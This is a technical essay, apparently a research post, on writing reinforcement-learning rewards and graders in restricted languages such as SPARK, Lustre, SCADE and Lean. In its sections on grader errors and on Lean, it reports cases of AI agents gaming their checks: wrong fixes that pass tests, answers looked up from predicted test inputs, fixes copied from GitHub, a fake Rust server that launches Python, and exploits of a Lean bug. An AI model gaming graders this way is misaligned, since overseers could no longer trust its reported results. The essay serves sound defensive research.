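One alternative is a *safety case*, in which the developer writes out the complete argument for a particular system instead of relying on a general standard. Writing out the argument would expose a missing reason, but only if someone reads it critically. After a British military Nimrod aircraft crashed in 2006, an independent review found that its safety case was worthless.

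The record of flight software failures supports the steps from high-level requirements to object code more strongly than the rest of the argument. According to Rushby, incident reports and anecdotal evidence trace essentially all such failures to faulty requirements and none to programming errors. That suggests that these steps, where restricted languages contribute, work very well. But avionics teams combine language restrictions with independent reviews and extensive testing, and nobody has measured how many programming errors would reach the aircraft if a team dropped one of the three.

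## What each restriction would catch in reward code

Reward code suffers from faulty requirements, as avionics software does. But it also contains many ordinary programming errors, and restricted languages can prevent some of them.

The published catalogues of faults in reinforcement learning exclude most ordinary errors. *Faults in Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs* (Nikanjam and colleagues, 2021) covers only faults specific to reinforcement learning with neural networks. *muPRL* (Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) extends that catalogue with a review of 2,787 discussions and code changes from Stack Exchange and GitHub. It lists 48 types of fault, eight of which concern the reward function. Most of the eight are poor design choices, such as badly chosen weights for competing aims, or a reward that comes too rarely for the system to learn from it. One of them, a reward function that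 does not cover everything the system might do, is closer to something a compiler can check. Ada, for instance, rejects a `case` statement that leaves out a possible value. The list also includes forgetting to reset the simulated world between *episodes*, the separate trials that make up training.

### Errors in graders of mathematics and code

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng et al., 2025) tested three automatic mathematics graders that use hand-written rules to compare a model's final answer with a reference answer. When these graders accepted an answer, it was correct more than 99% of the time, but on average they rejected 14% of correct answers. They did worse on answers from stronger models, which solve harder problems and write their results in more varied forms.

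*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) studied which correct answers such graders reject. Xin rewrote answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a full stop, and collected 307,420 verdicts from four graders. The graders accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of these rewrites. For one widely used library in its default configuration, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the wrong rejections. The library accepted 1/2, for example, but rejected 1/2 followed by a full stop.

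Another of the four graders accepted wrong answers. It allowed a difference of one part in 10,000:

|answer − reference| ≤ 0.0001 × |reference|

The grader allows an error of up to 0.9999 when the reference is 9,999, so it rejects 10,000. When the reference is 10,000, the allowed error rises to 1 and the grader accepts 10,001. Xin found that the grader rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one when it was 10,000 or more. It also stopped with an error on 12.7% of the harmless rewrites.

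Xin did not train any models, so the audit doesn't show how much these errors affect training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments on a simple task and found that consistent grading errors could make training slow down, plateau or collapse. The outcome depended on the pattern of errors, so the overall error rate was a poor guide to it.

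Code graders usually run tests. Rajan (2026), in *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, asked language models to write wrong bug fixes that would still pass the tests for 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports from Python projects. Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded on 22.4% of the tasks and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 57.8%. These figures count any fix that behaves differently from the project's own, and some of the differences may be harmless. The rates drop to 8.2% and 21.8% when counting only fixes that behave differently on inputs the bug report describes.

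Rajan also examined 873 successful attempts from a public training set. A model reviewer judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes that had passed the tests and been rewarded. One fix recognised the random numbers the tests would use and looked up the answers in a table.

Sometimes the tests are adequate but the program that runs them is faulty. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which correcting the code that reads test logs changed 64 verdicts on one part of SWE-bench and 79 on another, overlapping part. In an older test set-up for PHP, a system modified the PHP interpreter, and the modified interpreter then helped to judge its own tests.

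### Faults a language could exclude

The broadest data come from *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training teams of language-model agents. The developers used 147 training environments, each with tasks and a grader, and audited them every one to three days during training. They merged 305 fixes across 114 of the environments' code repositories. The table below gives their overlapping counts of the main faults in grading and reward. The right-hand column is inferred from the rules of the restricted languages, since the developers did not sort the faults this way.

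| Fault | Environments | What a restricted language could do |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback reveals the reference answer or the hidden tests | 60 | Prevent many cases, if the code that writes feedback never receives the answer |
| The grader marks repeated submissions again | 48 | Make the stored state visible, but the team must write the rule |
| Swapped arguments, wrong units, wrong references, impossible tasks | 34 | Prevent the first two with distinct types |
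| Agents interfere through shared files, counters or graders | 24 | Prevent interference inside the program, but not through files |
| A constant answer earns much of the score | 16 | Nothing |
| The submission hands its work to a forbidden tool | 15 | Help, if the restriction applies to the submission |
| The agent can find the solution in files, project history or online | 14 | Nothing |
| The reward pays for the wrong behaviour | 11 | Nothing |

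In most of the leaky environments, the reference escaped through feedback text, attached metadata or error messages. Flow analysis can catch many leaks through feedback if scoring and feedback are separate procedures. The first procedure compares the submission with the reference and returns a score. The second receives only the score and writes the feedback. If the second procedure's SPARK contract declares that it reads nothing else, GNATprove will reject any version that prints the reference.

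Types and proofs cannot catch the constant-answer faults. One environment asked agents for a program that separates valid cryptographic test cases from invalid ones. For each group of cases, it multiplied the share of valid cases judged correctly by the share of invalid ones judged correctly. A program that always answers "valid" gets 1 × 0 = 0, but one that flips a coin gets ½ × ½ = ¼. Over all the groups, the coin-flipper would have earned about 12,200 points, against 1,500 for a genuine but incomplete program. Adding the two shares and subtracting 1 gives zero to both the coin-flipper and the program that always answers "valid". Both formulas are equally easy to write in SPARK or Lustre, and both compute exactly what the programmer specified.

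Language rules also fail when the weakness lies outside the program. In one set of bug-fixing tasks, the developers removed the official fixes from the project history that agents could read. In the next audit, agents had downloaded the code or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. Those sessions averaged a score of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others.

A language subset proved useful in checking the agents' own programs. In some tasks, agents had to write a system from scratch in Rust, and one agent's "Rust" database server just launched a Python server. The developers now compile submissions with `unsafe` code forbidden and reject any finished program that imports the functions for starting another program. The second check depends on the first, because `unsafe` code could contain machine instructions that start another program without importing those functions.

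### A robot rewarded for approaching a goal

A small invented example shows more exactly what each approach catches. A robot moves along a line, and its reward at each step is the fraction of the remaining distance that it has just covered:

```python
previous = 10.0

def reward(robot):
    global previous
    distance = abs(robot.target - robot.position)
    result = (previous - distance) / previous
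    previous = distance
    return result
```

The function has three faults:

- *Division by zero.* When the robot arrives, `previous` becomes 0 and the next call fails. If the training program discards failed episodes, it discards the ones in which the robot succeeded. If it records a zero instead, it may teach the robot to stop just short. *Avalon-M1* warns of this effect: failures that depend on behaviour bias what the system learns.
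- *Hidden state.* Nothing resets `previous` between episodes. If one episode ends 8 metres from the target and the next begins at 2, the robot gets (8 − 2)/8 = 0.75 for standing still. Training can therefore favour ending each episode far away.
- *An input the robot controls.* `target` is the point the robot is currently steering towards, which its policy chooses. The programmer should have used the fixed goal. The robot can earn the reward by choosing a target next to itself.

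**MISRA-style rules.** If the team translated the function into C line by line, a sound analyser such as Astrée would report the division, which MISRA's directive on run-time failures covers only in general terms. The other two faults would go undetected. Holzmann's rule to declare data in the smallest possible scope would move `previous` inside the function, but the variable would have to be `static` to work, so it would still keep its value between calls. C's `const` keyword can stop the reward code from changing `target`, but it cannot stop the robot from doing so.

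**SPARK.** If the team declares distances with a range of 0 to 100 metres, GNATprove cannot prove that the divisor is never 0, so it reports the division. If the reward has a range of −1 to 1, the tool also reports that the result can leave it: moving from 1 metre away to 10 gives −9. An ordinary SPARK function may not change `Previous`, so the reward has to become a procedure with declared inputs and outputs:

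```ada
procedure Score_Step (Result : out Float)
  with Global => (Input  => (Position, Goal),
                  In_Out => Previous);

procedure Run_Episode (Total : out Float)
  with Global => (Input  => Goal,
                  Output => (Position, Target, Previous));
```

The second contract lists `Previous` only as an output, so an episode must not use the value left over from the episode before it. According to AdaCore, a procedure must set such a variable before anything reads it. If `Run_Episode` calls `Score_Step` without first setting `Previous`, GNATprove reports that `Previous` is not an input in the contract. If the programmer had listed it under `In_Out`, GNATprove would accept the leftover value.

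`Score_Step` does not list `Target`, so GNATprove also rejects any code in it that reads `Target`. But a programmer who believes the reward needs `Target` will add it to the list, and SPARK has no concept of a variable that the robot should not control. A reviewer could compare the variables the reward reads with those the policy can change. This takes judgement, because `Position` would be in both groups, and the robot is supposed to change its position.

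**Lustre.** The same reward as a node looks like this:

```
node reward(position, goal : real) returns (r : real);
var distance, previous : real;
let
  distance = if position > goal then position - goal
             else goal - position;
  previous = distance -> pre distance;
  r = (previous - distance) / previous;
tel
```

The node can read only its two inputs, so it cannot use the robot's target unless someone connects the target to `goal`. The single `pre` shows exactly what the node stores. But `->` applies only when the program starts, so the second episode would still begin with the distance left over from the first. Colaço and colleagues describe a SCADE 6 construct that prevents this. Writing `(restart reward every new_episode)(position, goal)` clears the node's memory at the start of each episode. A team can also declare the reward as a `function` rather than a `node`. The compiler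 then rejects any memory inside it, so the caller has to supply the previous distance, but neither change prevents the division by zero.

| Fault | MISRA-style rules | SPARK | Lustre or SCADE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Division by zero | Only with a sound analyser | Caught | Missed |
| Distance left over from the last episode | Missed | Caught if the episode's contract excludes it | Visible, and prevented by `restart` |
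| Target chosen by the robot | Missed | Caught if not a declared input | Excluded unless someone connects it |

### A reward that passes every check

Suppose the team corrects all three faults. It drops the division, resets the memory and uses the fixed goal. The robot sometimes has to back away from an obstacle, and the engineers don't want to punish it for that, so they write:

reward = max(0, previous distance − distance)

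With whole-number distances from 0 to 100, this reward cannot overflow or leave its range. Its memory is explicit, and it uses the intended inputs. A range type may even have led the team to this formula. If the team had declared that rewards run from 0 to 100, GNATprove would have flagged the plain difference, which can be negative, and the quickest fix is `max`.

A robot that starts 3 metres from the goal and goes straight there earns 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. A robot that moves back and forth between 3 metres and 2 earns 1 each time it approaches and loses nothing when it retreats. After 1,000 steps it is back at 3 metres and has earned 500.

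Without the `max`, the rewards over T steps cancel in pairs, because each distance appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(d₀ − d₁) + (d₁ − d₂) + … + (d_T₋₁ − d_T) = d₀ − d_T

Without the `max`, the total reward is the starting distance minus the final distance, so the alternating robot earns 3 − 3 = 0 and the direct one earns 3 − 0 = 3. Putting the `max` back adds the total distance the robot has retreated, which is 500 metres for the alternating robot. The `max` that the engineers included to allow for detours therefore rewards the robot for making them.

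Real projects have made the same mistake. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal. They first rewarded driving towards the goal without punishing driving away, and the cyclist rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*). *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (2026) uses planted bugs, including one where a traffic-light controller switches back and forth, which raises the number of cars passing per second while the queues grow.

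### Potential-based shaping

Engineers usually add a distance reward as guidance on top of the reward for the real task, a practice called *reward shaping*. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when such guidance leaves the best policy unchanged. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds this to the reward for moving from s to s′:

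F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the *discount factor*, a number no greater than 1 by which the learner multiplies the value of a reward for each step of delay. If γ = 1 and the potential is minus the distance to the goal, F is the previous distance minus the new one, which is the robot's reward without the `max`. If γ is less than 1, the new distance must be multiplied by γ for the terms to cancel.

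Over a whole episode the discounted sum is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the potential is 0 when the episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains. This term depends only on where the episode started, so it shifts every policy's expected total by the same amount and leaves the policies' ranking unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) states this as a lemma for all policies. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that guidance of any other form will change the best policy in at least one task.

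The condition on the final state is easy to overlook, and Thomas and colleagues include a nonzero terminal potential in their list of real faults. For the robot, setting the final potential to 0 would add a last reward equal to the remaining distance, so every episode would earn exactly 3 in total. This is correct for guidance, which should be neutral, but the robot would then need a separate reward for reaching the goal. The plain difference works as the robot's only reward because it leaves out this last reward, so episodes that end closer to the goal earn more.

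A restricted language could build the theorem in. The programmer would write only Φ, and the compiler would generate the difference and set the final potential to 0. The guidance in an accepted program could then never reward going in circles, much as no Lustre program can need unlimited memory. The guarantee would not extend to the main reward, which the programmer would still have to get right, and it would require Φ to stay the same throughout training. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) points out that many current methods revise their guidance as the system learns, which the 1999 result does not cover.

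### Finding the loop with a model checker

A model checker can find the fault in the `max` version, but only if someone asks about the total. An engineer might begin with properties like these:

- The reward is never negative.
- The reward in one step is never more than the distance the robot can travel in that step.
- The reward is positive exactly when the robot has moved closer to the goal.

All three are true. The last is a precise statement of what the engineers set out to do, and a proof of it would look reassuring.

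The property that fails is "total reward never exceeds the starting distance". In Lustre, an observer can add up the rewards and compare the sum with the first distance:

```
node check(distance : int) returns (ok : bool);
var r, total, start : int;
let
  r     = 0 -> if distance < pre distance
               then pre distance - distance else 0;
  total = r -> pre total + r;
  start = distance -> pre start;
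  ok    = total <= start;
tel
```

The engineer also has to state that distances are never negative, or the tool may report an impossible violation. If the robot starts at a distance of 3 metres and moves at most 1 metre per step, the shortest violations take five moves. One example is 3, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, which earns 4. The robot still reaches the goal, so the engineer has to recognise that a single step back earned it 1 extra and that it can repeat the step.

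The property is true for the version without the `max`, but k-induction can prove it only after the engineer or the tool adds the fact that the total always equals the starting distance minus the current distance.

The language restrictions make this analysis practical. The node has a few stored integers and one named input, so a tool can follow every possible run. In the Python version, the reward might depend on anything in the program. But even with the restrictions, someone has to think of checking whether the total is limited, and an engineer who has thought of that has probably already noticed the problem with `max`.

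A tool could check every reward program for loops in which the system returns to an earlier state with a net gain in reward. It would flag the alternating robot and the boat circling in CoastRunners, but also a warehouse robot that earns a point for each delivery and comes back for the next box, which is what its designers want. A person would therefore have to decide whether each loop is a fault.

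Even the right property applies only to the distance the program receives. If the robot learns to press its range sensor against a wall so that the sensor reads 0, it earns the full 3 points without going near the goal, and the total still never exceeds the starting distance.

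## Languages already used to write rewards

Developers usually write reward code in ordinary Python, and language models now write some of it. Researchers have also designed languages for rewards, and a few restrict the programmer almost as tightly as Lustre does. The designers mostly wanted faster learning or an easier way to describe tasks, so they left out some of what a certifier would ask for.

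### Python rewards written by language models

*Eureka* (2023) set the pattern for using a language model to write rewards. GPT-4 reads a description of a robot task and writes several reward functions. The system trains a policy with each one, measures how well the policy does the task, and gives the results to GPT-4, which writes improved versions. These rewards matched or beat human-written ones on every task in one set of simulated robots, and on 15 of 20 tasks with robot hands. Most of the generated rewards correlated only weakly with the human-written rewards they outperformed, so an engineer could not check them by comparing them with the human-written ones.

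Each candidate reward does have to run, and the policy trained on it has to do well on a separate measure of success. That measure can catch faults that no language rule would, such as the previous section's reward for moving back and forth. But somebody has to write it, and it can be wrong too. If it were the game's score, a reward that sent the CoastRunners boat in circles would pass.

A successor, *RF-Agent* (2026), prompts the language model to write TorchScript-compatible code. TorchScript is a subset of Python that a compiler can translate into faster code. The subset is there for speed, but its compiler would also have rejected the previous section's robot reward, which kept a distance in a global variable from one episode to the next, because TorchScript has no `global` statement. The compiler would still have accepted the division by zero, which gives an infinite or undefined number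 on the arrays such rewards use and doesn't stop the program.

Graders of model answers need a different check, because a model can search for answers that a grader wrongly accepts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) put realistic bugs into graders for mathematics, code and structured commands to other software. Simple search and small-scale reinforcement learning both exploited the bugs to get high scores for wrong answers. The paper advises developers to *fuzz* a grader before training (run it on many generated inputs) and to inspect the cases where a strict and a lenient version disagree. Fuzzing takes little effort and works on any Python program, but it isn't sound, so it can miss wrong verdicts.

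### Reward machines

A *reward machine* is a finite table of states and events that determines the reward at each step. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, use the example of a robot that must fetch coffee and bring it to an office without stepping on any decorations:

| Current state | Event | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
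| No coffee | Reaches the coffee | Has coffee | 0 |
| No coffee | Anything else | No coffee | 0 |
| Has coffee | Steps on a decoration | End | 0 |
| Has coffee | Reaches the office | End | 1 |
| Has coffee | Anything else | Has coffee | 0 |

An engineer could write the same table as a SCADE state machine, which would give it an exact meaning and fixed limits on memory and time.

The table also makes it easy to answer the previous section's question of whether rewards can be endless. The total reward can grow without limit only if the table contains a loop whose rewards add up to more than zero, and standard graph algorithms find such loops. The coffee machine has none, so no robot can earn more than 1. If an engineer added a reward of 0.5 for picking up the coffee, and a row that returned the machine to its first state when the robot put the coffee down, the robot could earn 0.5 repeatedly,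 and the algorithm would report the loop. Another of the paper's tasks includes such a loop intentionally, giving a simulated running robot 1,000 points for every lap between two places.

Toro Icarte and colleagues designed reward machines to speed up learning. The learning program can read the table, so it can work out what each step would have earned in every state of the machine and learn from all of these results at once. With this method, the running robot completed about 9 laps per episode. A standard method that treated the reward as a black box did no better than chance after 30 million steps.

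The table can also generate guidance rewards automatically, using the potentials described in the previous section. For the coffee robot, with a discount factor of 0.9, the potential is −0.9 before it has the coffee, −1 while it carries the coffee and 0 at the end. The guidance for a step is 0.9 times the new potential minus the old one:

- Waiting without coffee: 0.9 × (−0.9) + 0.9 = 0.09
- Picking up the coffee: 0.9 × (−1) + 0.9 = 0
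- Breaking a decoration without coffee: 0.9 × 0 + 0.9 = 0.9

Reading a reward line by line can mislead, even when the program is a table of six rows. A reviewer who saw a reward of 0.9 for breaking a decoration would probably object, and Toro Icarte and colleagues themselves point it out. But the reward does no harm over a whole episode, because every course of action adds the same total in guidance. A robot that breaks a decoration at once gets 0.9, and one that waits forever gets 0.09 + 0.9 × 0.09 + 0.9² × 0.09 + …, which also comes to 0.9. Delivering the coffee is therefore still the best policy.

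### Code outside the machine

A reward machine relies on a separate *labelling function* to detect events and label them "coffee", "office" or "decoration". *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) calls it a common assumption that the simulator supplies this function. The function is usually ordinary code, so it can contain any of the faults in the previous section. If it outputs "office" whenever the robot faces the office door, the reward machine will work as designed but reward the robot for facing the door, and the robot will learn to do that.

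The full version of the language is even less restrictive. Each state can contain a complete reward function instead of a fixed number, so a machine with a single state can express any reward that depends only on the current step, including the points in CoastRunners. Toro Icarte and colleagues accept that reward machines do not stop a system from maximising its reward in unintended ways.

In *On Tackling Complex Tasks with Reward Machines and Signal Temporal Logics*, Gómez Ruiz, Dang and Donzé (2026) write part of the labelling in a formal language too. They generate events from formulas in signal temporal logic, which describes how measured quantities change over time. They work at Verimag, the laboratory that developed Lustre, but their method doesn't use Lustre.

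Reward machines cannot count without limit, because each count needs its own state. Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli remove this restriction by using a language for monitoring running software in *Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (2025). In one task, the system reads a number N from 1 to 10 and must later visit a certain square N times. Their method learned the task for every N. A rival method with counters, which the researchers had set up for numbers up to 3, failed for larger numbers.

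Because of this extra freedom, a monitor in this language may have infinitely many states, and Donnelly and colleagues leave open which questions about it are decidable. Lustre is a compromise for this task, since a program can count with one fixed-size integer, as the alarm in the Lustre section did.

The same experiments show why a reward's memory should be explicit. Without the monitor's state as input, the learning system did not learn the task reliably. The same move sometimes earned a reward and sometimes a penalty, depending on events the system had no record of. A Lustre compiler already lists everything a program stores, so a team would know exactly what to include in the policy's input.

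### SPECTRL

SPECTRL starts from a short description of the task. Jothimurugan, Alur and Bastani (2020), in *A Composable Specification Language for Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, give the example of a drone that must fly to a place q and then to a place p, without hitting an obstacle O or running out of fuel:

```
achieve (reach q; reach p)
ensuring (avoid O and fuel > 0)
```

The language has only four constructs: achieve a condition, ensure a condition throughout, do one task after another, and do either of two tasks. The compiler turns a task description into a *task monitor*, which resembles a reward machine but also has a fixed number of registers for storing measurements.

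For the drone, the monitor has four registers. Two contain 1 minus the distance to q and to p when the drone reached them. The others contain the smallest distance to the obstacle and the lowest fuel level so far. The final reward is the smallest of the four, so it is positive only if the drone met every condition. Suppose the drone came within 0.3 of q and 0.1 of p, stayed at least 0.5 from the obstacle, and never had less than 2 litres of fuel. Its reward is

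min(0.7, 0.9, 0.5, 2) = 0.5

The drone can earn more only by keeping further from the obstacle. But if the engineer records fuel as a fraction of the tank and the lowest level was 0.2, the reward becomes 0.2 and the drone learns to save fuel instead. The task is the same in both versions, but the choice of unit changes what the system tries to improve, and the engineer gets no warning that the formula compares distances with fuel.

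The compiler also gives partial credit for unfinished tasks. Jothimurugan and colleagues prove that this leaves the best policy unchanged when actions have predictable results, and report that it also works well in practice when they don't. SPECTRL's policies succeeded at least 97% of the time on every task in their simulated benchmark. The basic conditions, such as "reach q", may be arbitrary functions, so SPECTRL, like reward machines, depends on code that the language doesn't restrict.

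### Temporal logic and the limits of learning

SPECTRL is a restricted language related to *linear temporal logic* (LTL), which engineers use to write requirements such as "always avoid the obstacle" or "eventually reach the goal". *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL* (2017) made an early case for using such a logic. It treats a reward function as a program whose output is a policy, and argues that people need a higher-level language because the right reward values differ between environments.

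A higher-level language needs a correct translator. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) traces the history for LTL. Researchers published a first translation into rewards in 2014, and in 2019 others found cases where it was incorrect. Later translations fixed this, but they have adjustable parameters. The best policy for the reward is guaranteed to be the best for the formula only as those parameters approach a limit that no real training run can reach. Certifiers hold code generators for aircraft to a much higher standard, because they want evidence that the translation is correct at the settings the project uses.

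Some of the difficulty comes from the requirements themselves. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) proves that for any formula about an unlimited future, no algorithm can guarantee, even with high probability, a nearly optimal policy after a preset number of trials. Algorithms can provide this guarantee for formulas that depend on a fixed number of steps.

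For example, a robot that must never slip might have two routes it can follow forever. The first is safe. On the second, it slips with a tiny probability p at each step. However small p is, a robot that stays on the second route will eventually slip and so fail the requirement. To tell the routes apart, the robot needs about 1/p steps of experience, and nobody can say in advance how small p might be. If the requirement instead covers only 100 steps and p is one in a billion, the chance of slipping on the second route is at most one in ten million, so choosing it hardly matters.

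The proof shows only that nobody can guarantee success in every environment, so training on such formulas may still work in some. A team that wants a guarantee has to give up requirements without a time limit, a restriction similar to Lustre's ban on open-ended loops. SPECTRL gives them up by fixing the length of each attempt. Translating a formula into a reward can also be simple when attempts are finite. *Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (2025) describes how to turn a formula into a finite automaton that gives a reward of 1 when the formula holds and 0 otherwise.

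### Stream languages that monitor aircraft

Outside control software, the languages most similar to Lustre are those for *runtime monitors*, programs that check a running system and raise an alarm when it breaks a requirement. Like reward code, a monitor reads a stream of observations and evaluates them.

RTLola comes from the CISPA research centre in Saarbrücken. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, in *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring*, develop a monitor that warns a drone about approaching aircraft. A simplified version looks like this:

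```
input distance: Float
output previous := distance.offset(by: -1).defaults(to: distance)
output closer := previous >= distance
trigger closer && distance < 0.1 "Too close"
```

`offset(by: -1)` works like Lustre's `pre`, and the programmer must supply a default for the first step. RTLola builds a graph of which streams use which, and marks each arrow with how far back in time it reaches. It rejects a program if the marks around any loop add up to zero, which is its version of Lustre's causality check. The largest mark on any use of a stream is also the number of that stream's old values to store, which is one for `distance`. In the basic language, the tool can therefore calculate the monitor's memory use before the monitor runs.

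Companies and institutes have used RTLola on real aircraft. Baumeister and colleagues cite its use on unmanned helicopters at the German Aerospace Center. *Monitoring Unmanned Aircraft* (2024) describes monitors for Volocopter's electric aircraft. RTLola translates these monitors into the configuration of a programmable chip.

The example also shows a risk of reusing a monitor as a reward. `closer` is true when the distance has shrunk or stayed the same, which is a sensible precaution for an alarm. But if a robot received one point for every step on which `closer` is true, it could earn the maximum reward by standing still.

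Copilot, NASA's stream language for monitors, goes further in checking the translation. Before generating C, its compiler confirms that every stream depends only on past values and needs a finite history. Each stream then becomes an array of fixed length, and the generated C has no loops or recursion. Scott, Perez and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)*, add a tool that proves, separately for each monitor, that the C behaves like the original program. The proof has two parts:

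1. At the start, the values in the C program's memory match the streams.
2. If they match before a step, they match after it, and both programs raise the same alarms with the same data.

The two programs then agree at every step, by induction. This takes less work than proving a whole compiler correct, as the developers of CompCert did. The team finished in just under a year and wrote fewer than 3,000 lines of new code. The tool found several bugs in Copilot's compiler. In one bug, the C version of the sign function returned 1 for an input of 0, where Copilot's definition gives 0. If a reward were the sign of the previous distance minus the current one, the compiled program would have rewarded a robot for standing still, even though the source was correct.

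Scott and colleagues used the tool for monitors that flew on drones at NASA's Langley Research Center. They still rely on the C compiler, which may change the program when it optimises. Their tool normally checks only that both versions apply the same floating-point operations in the same order. The flight team relied on randomised tests and measurements for the limits on time and memory. The researchers distinguish *verifying* a monitor, which their tool does, from *validating* it, which means showing that it enforces what people intended.

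### FRET

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool, FRET, addresses the step before programming. Engineers write requirements in restricted English with fixed fields, for example:

```
when distance < 5 the robot shall within 2 seconds satisfy speed = 0
```

A requirement in FRET is a sentence whose fields are a condition, a component, the word "shall", a time limit and a response. Engineers can also add a mode of operation and a probability. *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) explains how FRET translates these sentences into temporal logic and then into Lustre code, and passes the result to Ogma, a NASA tool that produces monitors.

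FRET can simulate a requirement to show the engineer which sequences of events satisfy it. It can also check *realisability*, meaning whether any system could satisfy all the requirements together. If another requirement forbade the robot to brake within 3 seconds of an alarm, the check could reveal the conflict before anyone trained a policy. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues found in four case studies that FRET helped them understand requirements and trace them to later specifications (*Adventures in FRET and Specification*, 2025). Users can also arrange requirements in a hierarchy, but according to *Plenty to FRET About* (2026), FRET uses the hierarchy only for organisation and doesn't check that meeting the detailed requirements guarantees meeting the general one.

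No published work appears to turn RTLola, Copilot, FRET or Lustre programs into rewards. The closest work is by Donnelly and colleagues, whose monitoring language lacks the memory limits that make these four attractive. There is no fundamental obstacle, since the previous section's robot reward took only a few lines of Lustre. One likely practical obstacle is that robot simulators often run thousands of copies at once on graphics processors. Reward code has to work on all of them together, but these tools produce code for a single machine.

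### Lean as a grader of proofs

Proof assistants are the most rigorous graders in wide use. A developer gives a language model a theorem written in Lean, the model writes a proof, and Lean checks whether the proof is valid. Only a small part of Lean, the *kernel*, has to be correct for the result to be reliable, because the kernel checks each step of the finished proof regardless of how the model found it.

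Training can expose flaws in the software around the kernel. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) uses a server that compiles each proof and reports success, errors, and any use of `sorry`, a placeholder that Lean accepts in place of a missing proof. In versions of Lean before 4.20.0, a bug let one command report success even though the kernel had not checked a proof. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) traces at least three published "proofs" by the model DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to this bug. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports nine kinds of cheating in code that compiled, and adds a check that compares the structure of each submission with that of the original problem.

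Developers respond by restricting what a submission may contain. Lean's reference manual recommends listing the *axioms* that a proof uses, which are the statements it accepts without proof. Three are standard:

- `propext`: two statements that imply each other are equal.
- `Quot.sound`: when a definition groups equivalent objects together, equivalent objects become equal.
- `Classical.choice`: one can pick an element from any collection that isn't empty.

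A missing proof appears in the list as a fourth axiom, `sorryAx`, so a grader can reject it. The manual treats unreviewed proofs by AI systems as potentially malicious and recommends a stricter tool for them, Comparator. According to Lean Reservoir's *Comparator* page, the tool builds the submission in isolation, confirms that it proves exactly the statement in a trusted file, rejects any axiom not on the project's list, and runs the proof through the kernel again. It can also use a second, independently written kernel.

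SafeVerify, another checker on Lean Reservoir, allows the same three axioms by default and rejects definitions marked `partial` or `unsafe`. Like SPARK, it therefore excludes functions that might never finish.

Together, these rules define a language subset more precisely than MISRA C's rules do. A tool can determine whether each submission complies, unless it runs out of time or memory, and grading requires no human judgement about the proof.

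None of this shows that the theorem is the one people meant. Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checks on about 10,000 problems in five widely used collections and their variants. They got 4,833 warnings, but many were for constructs that only might be wrong, and some problems appear in several variants. A machine-checked result, such as a counterexample to the supposed theorem, confirmed the fault in 398 cases.

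Some faults come from Lean's conventions. Subtraction of natural numbers never goes below zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives 0. These definitions remove run-time errors but can change what a problem means. Other faults come from contradictory assumptions. One problem concerned the smallest period of a repeating sequence. Its formal version assumed that no smaller number was a period but did not exclude 0, which is trivially a period, so the assumptions could never hold. As with a contradictory SPARK contract, anything can be proved from such assumptions, so a model could earn the reward without doing the mathematics.

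The risk grows when the model supplies part of the statement. In an example from Lean Reservoir, the model must determine whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, is true. It has to define an answer and prove that the hypothesis is equivalent to it. If it defines the answer as "the Riemann hypothesis", the proof takes one line and passes every check. The tool's developers therefore require an additional reviewer for all such tasks.

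### The reward languages beside the certified ones

The table below leaves out the functions that detect events for reward machines and SPECTRL, which can be arbitrary code.

| Language | Exact semantics | Memory and time | Automatic checks | Translation to running code | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISRA C | If the code complies | Easier to calculate | Coding rules, some undecidable | Ordinary compiler or CompCert | Deviation records |
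| SPARK | Yes | Calculated separately | Contracts, run-time errors | Ordinary compiler and tests | Marked in the code for review |
| SCADE | Yes | Limits guaranteed | Four compiler checks, model checking | Qualified generator | Imported C, checked separately |
| Simple reward machine | Yes | Limits guaranteed | Loops that earn reward | Research software | No process |
| SPECTRL | Yes | Fixed number of registers | Few | Research software with written proofs | No process |
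| Copilot | Yes | Fixed memory, no loops | Stated properties | Proof for each program | Declared assumptions |
| Lean as a grader | Yes | Needs a time limit | Validity of each proof | Kernel checks the result | Extra axioms, listed by name |
| Python | No official formal definition | No limits | Tests, fuzzing | Ordinary interpreter | Nothing is forbidden |

The reward languages are strongest in their semantics and weakest in how they handle exceptions to their rules. A reward machine's guarantees don't cover a labelling function written in Python, but the engineer who writes one doesn't have to record or justify this. MISRA C requires a project to at least identify any conversion of a number to a hardware address, which is a much smaller departure.

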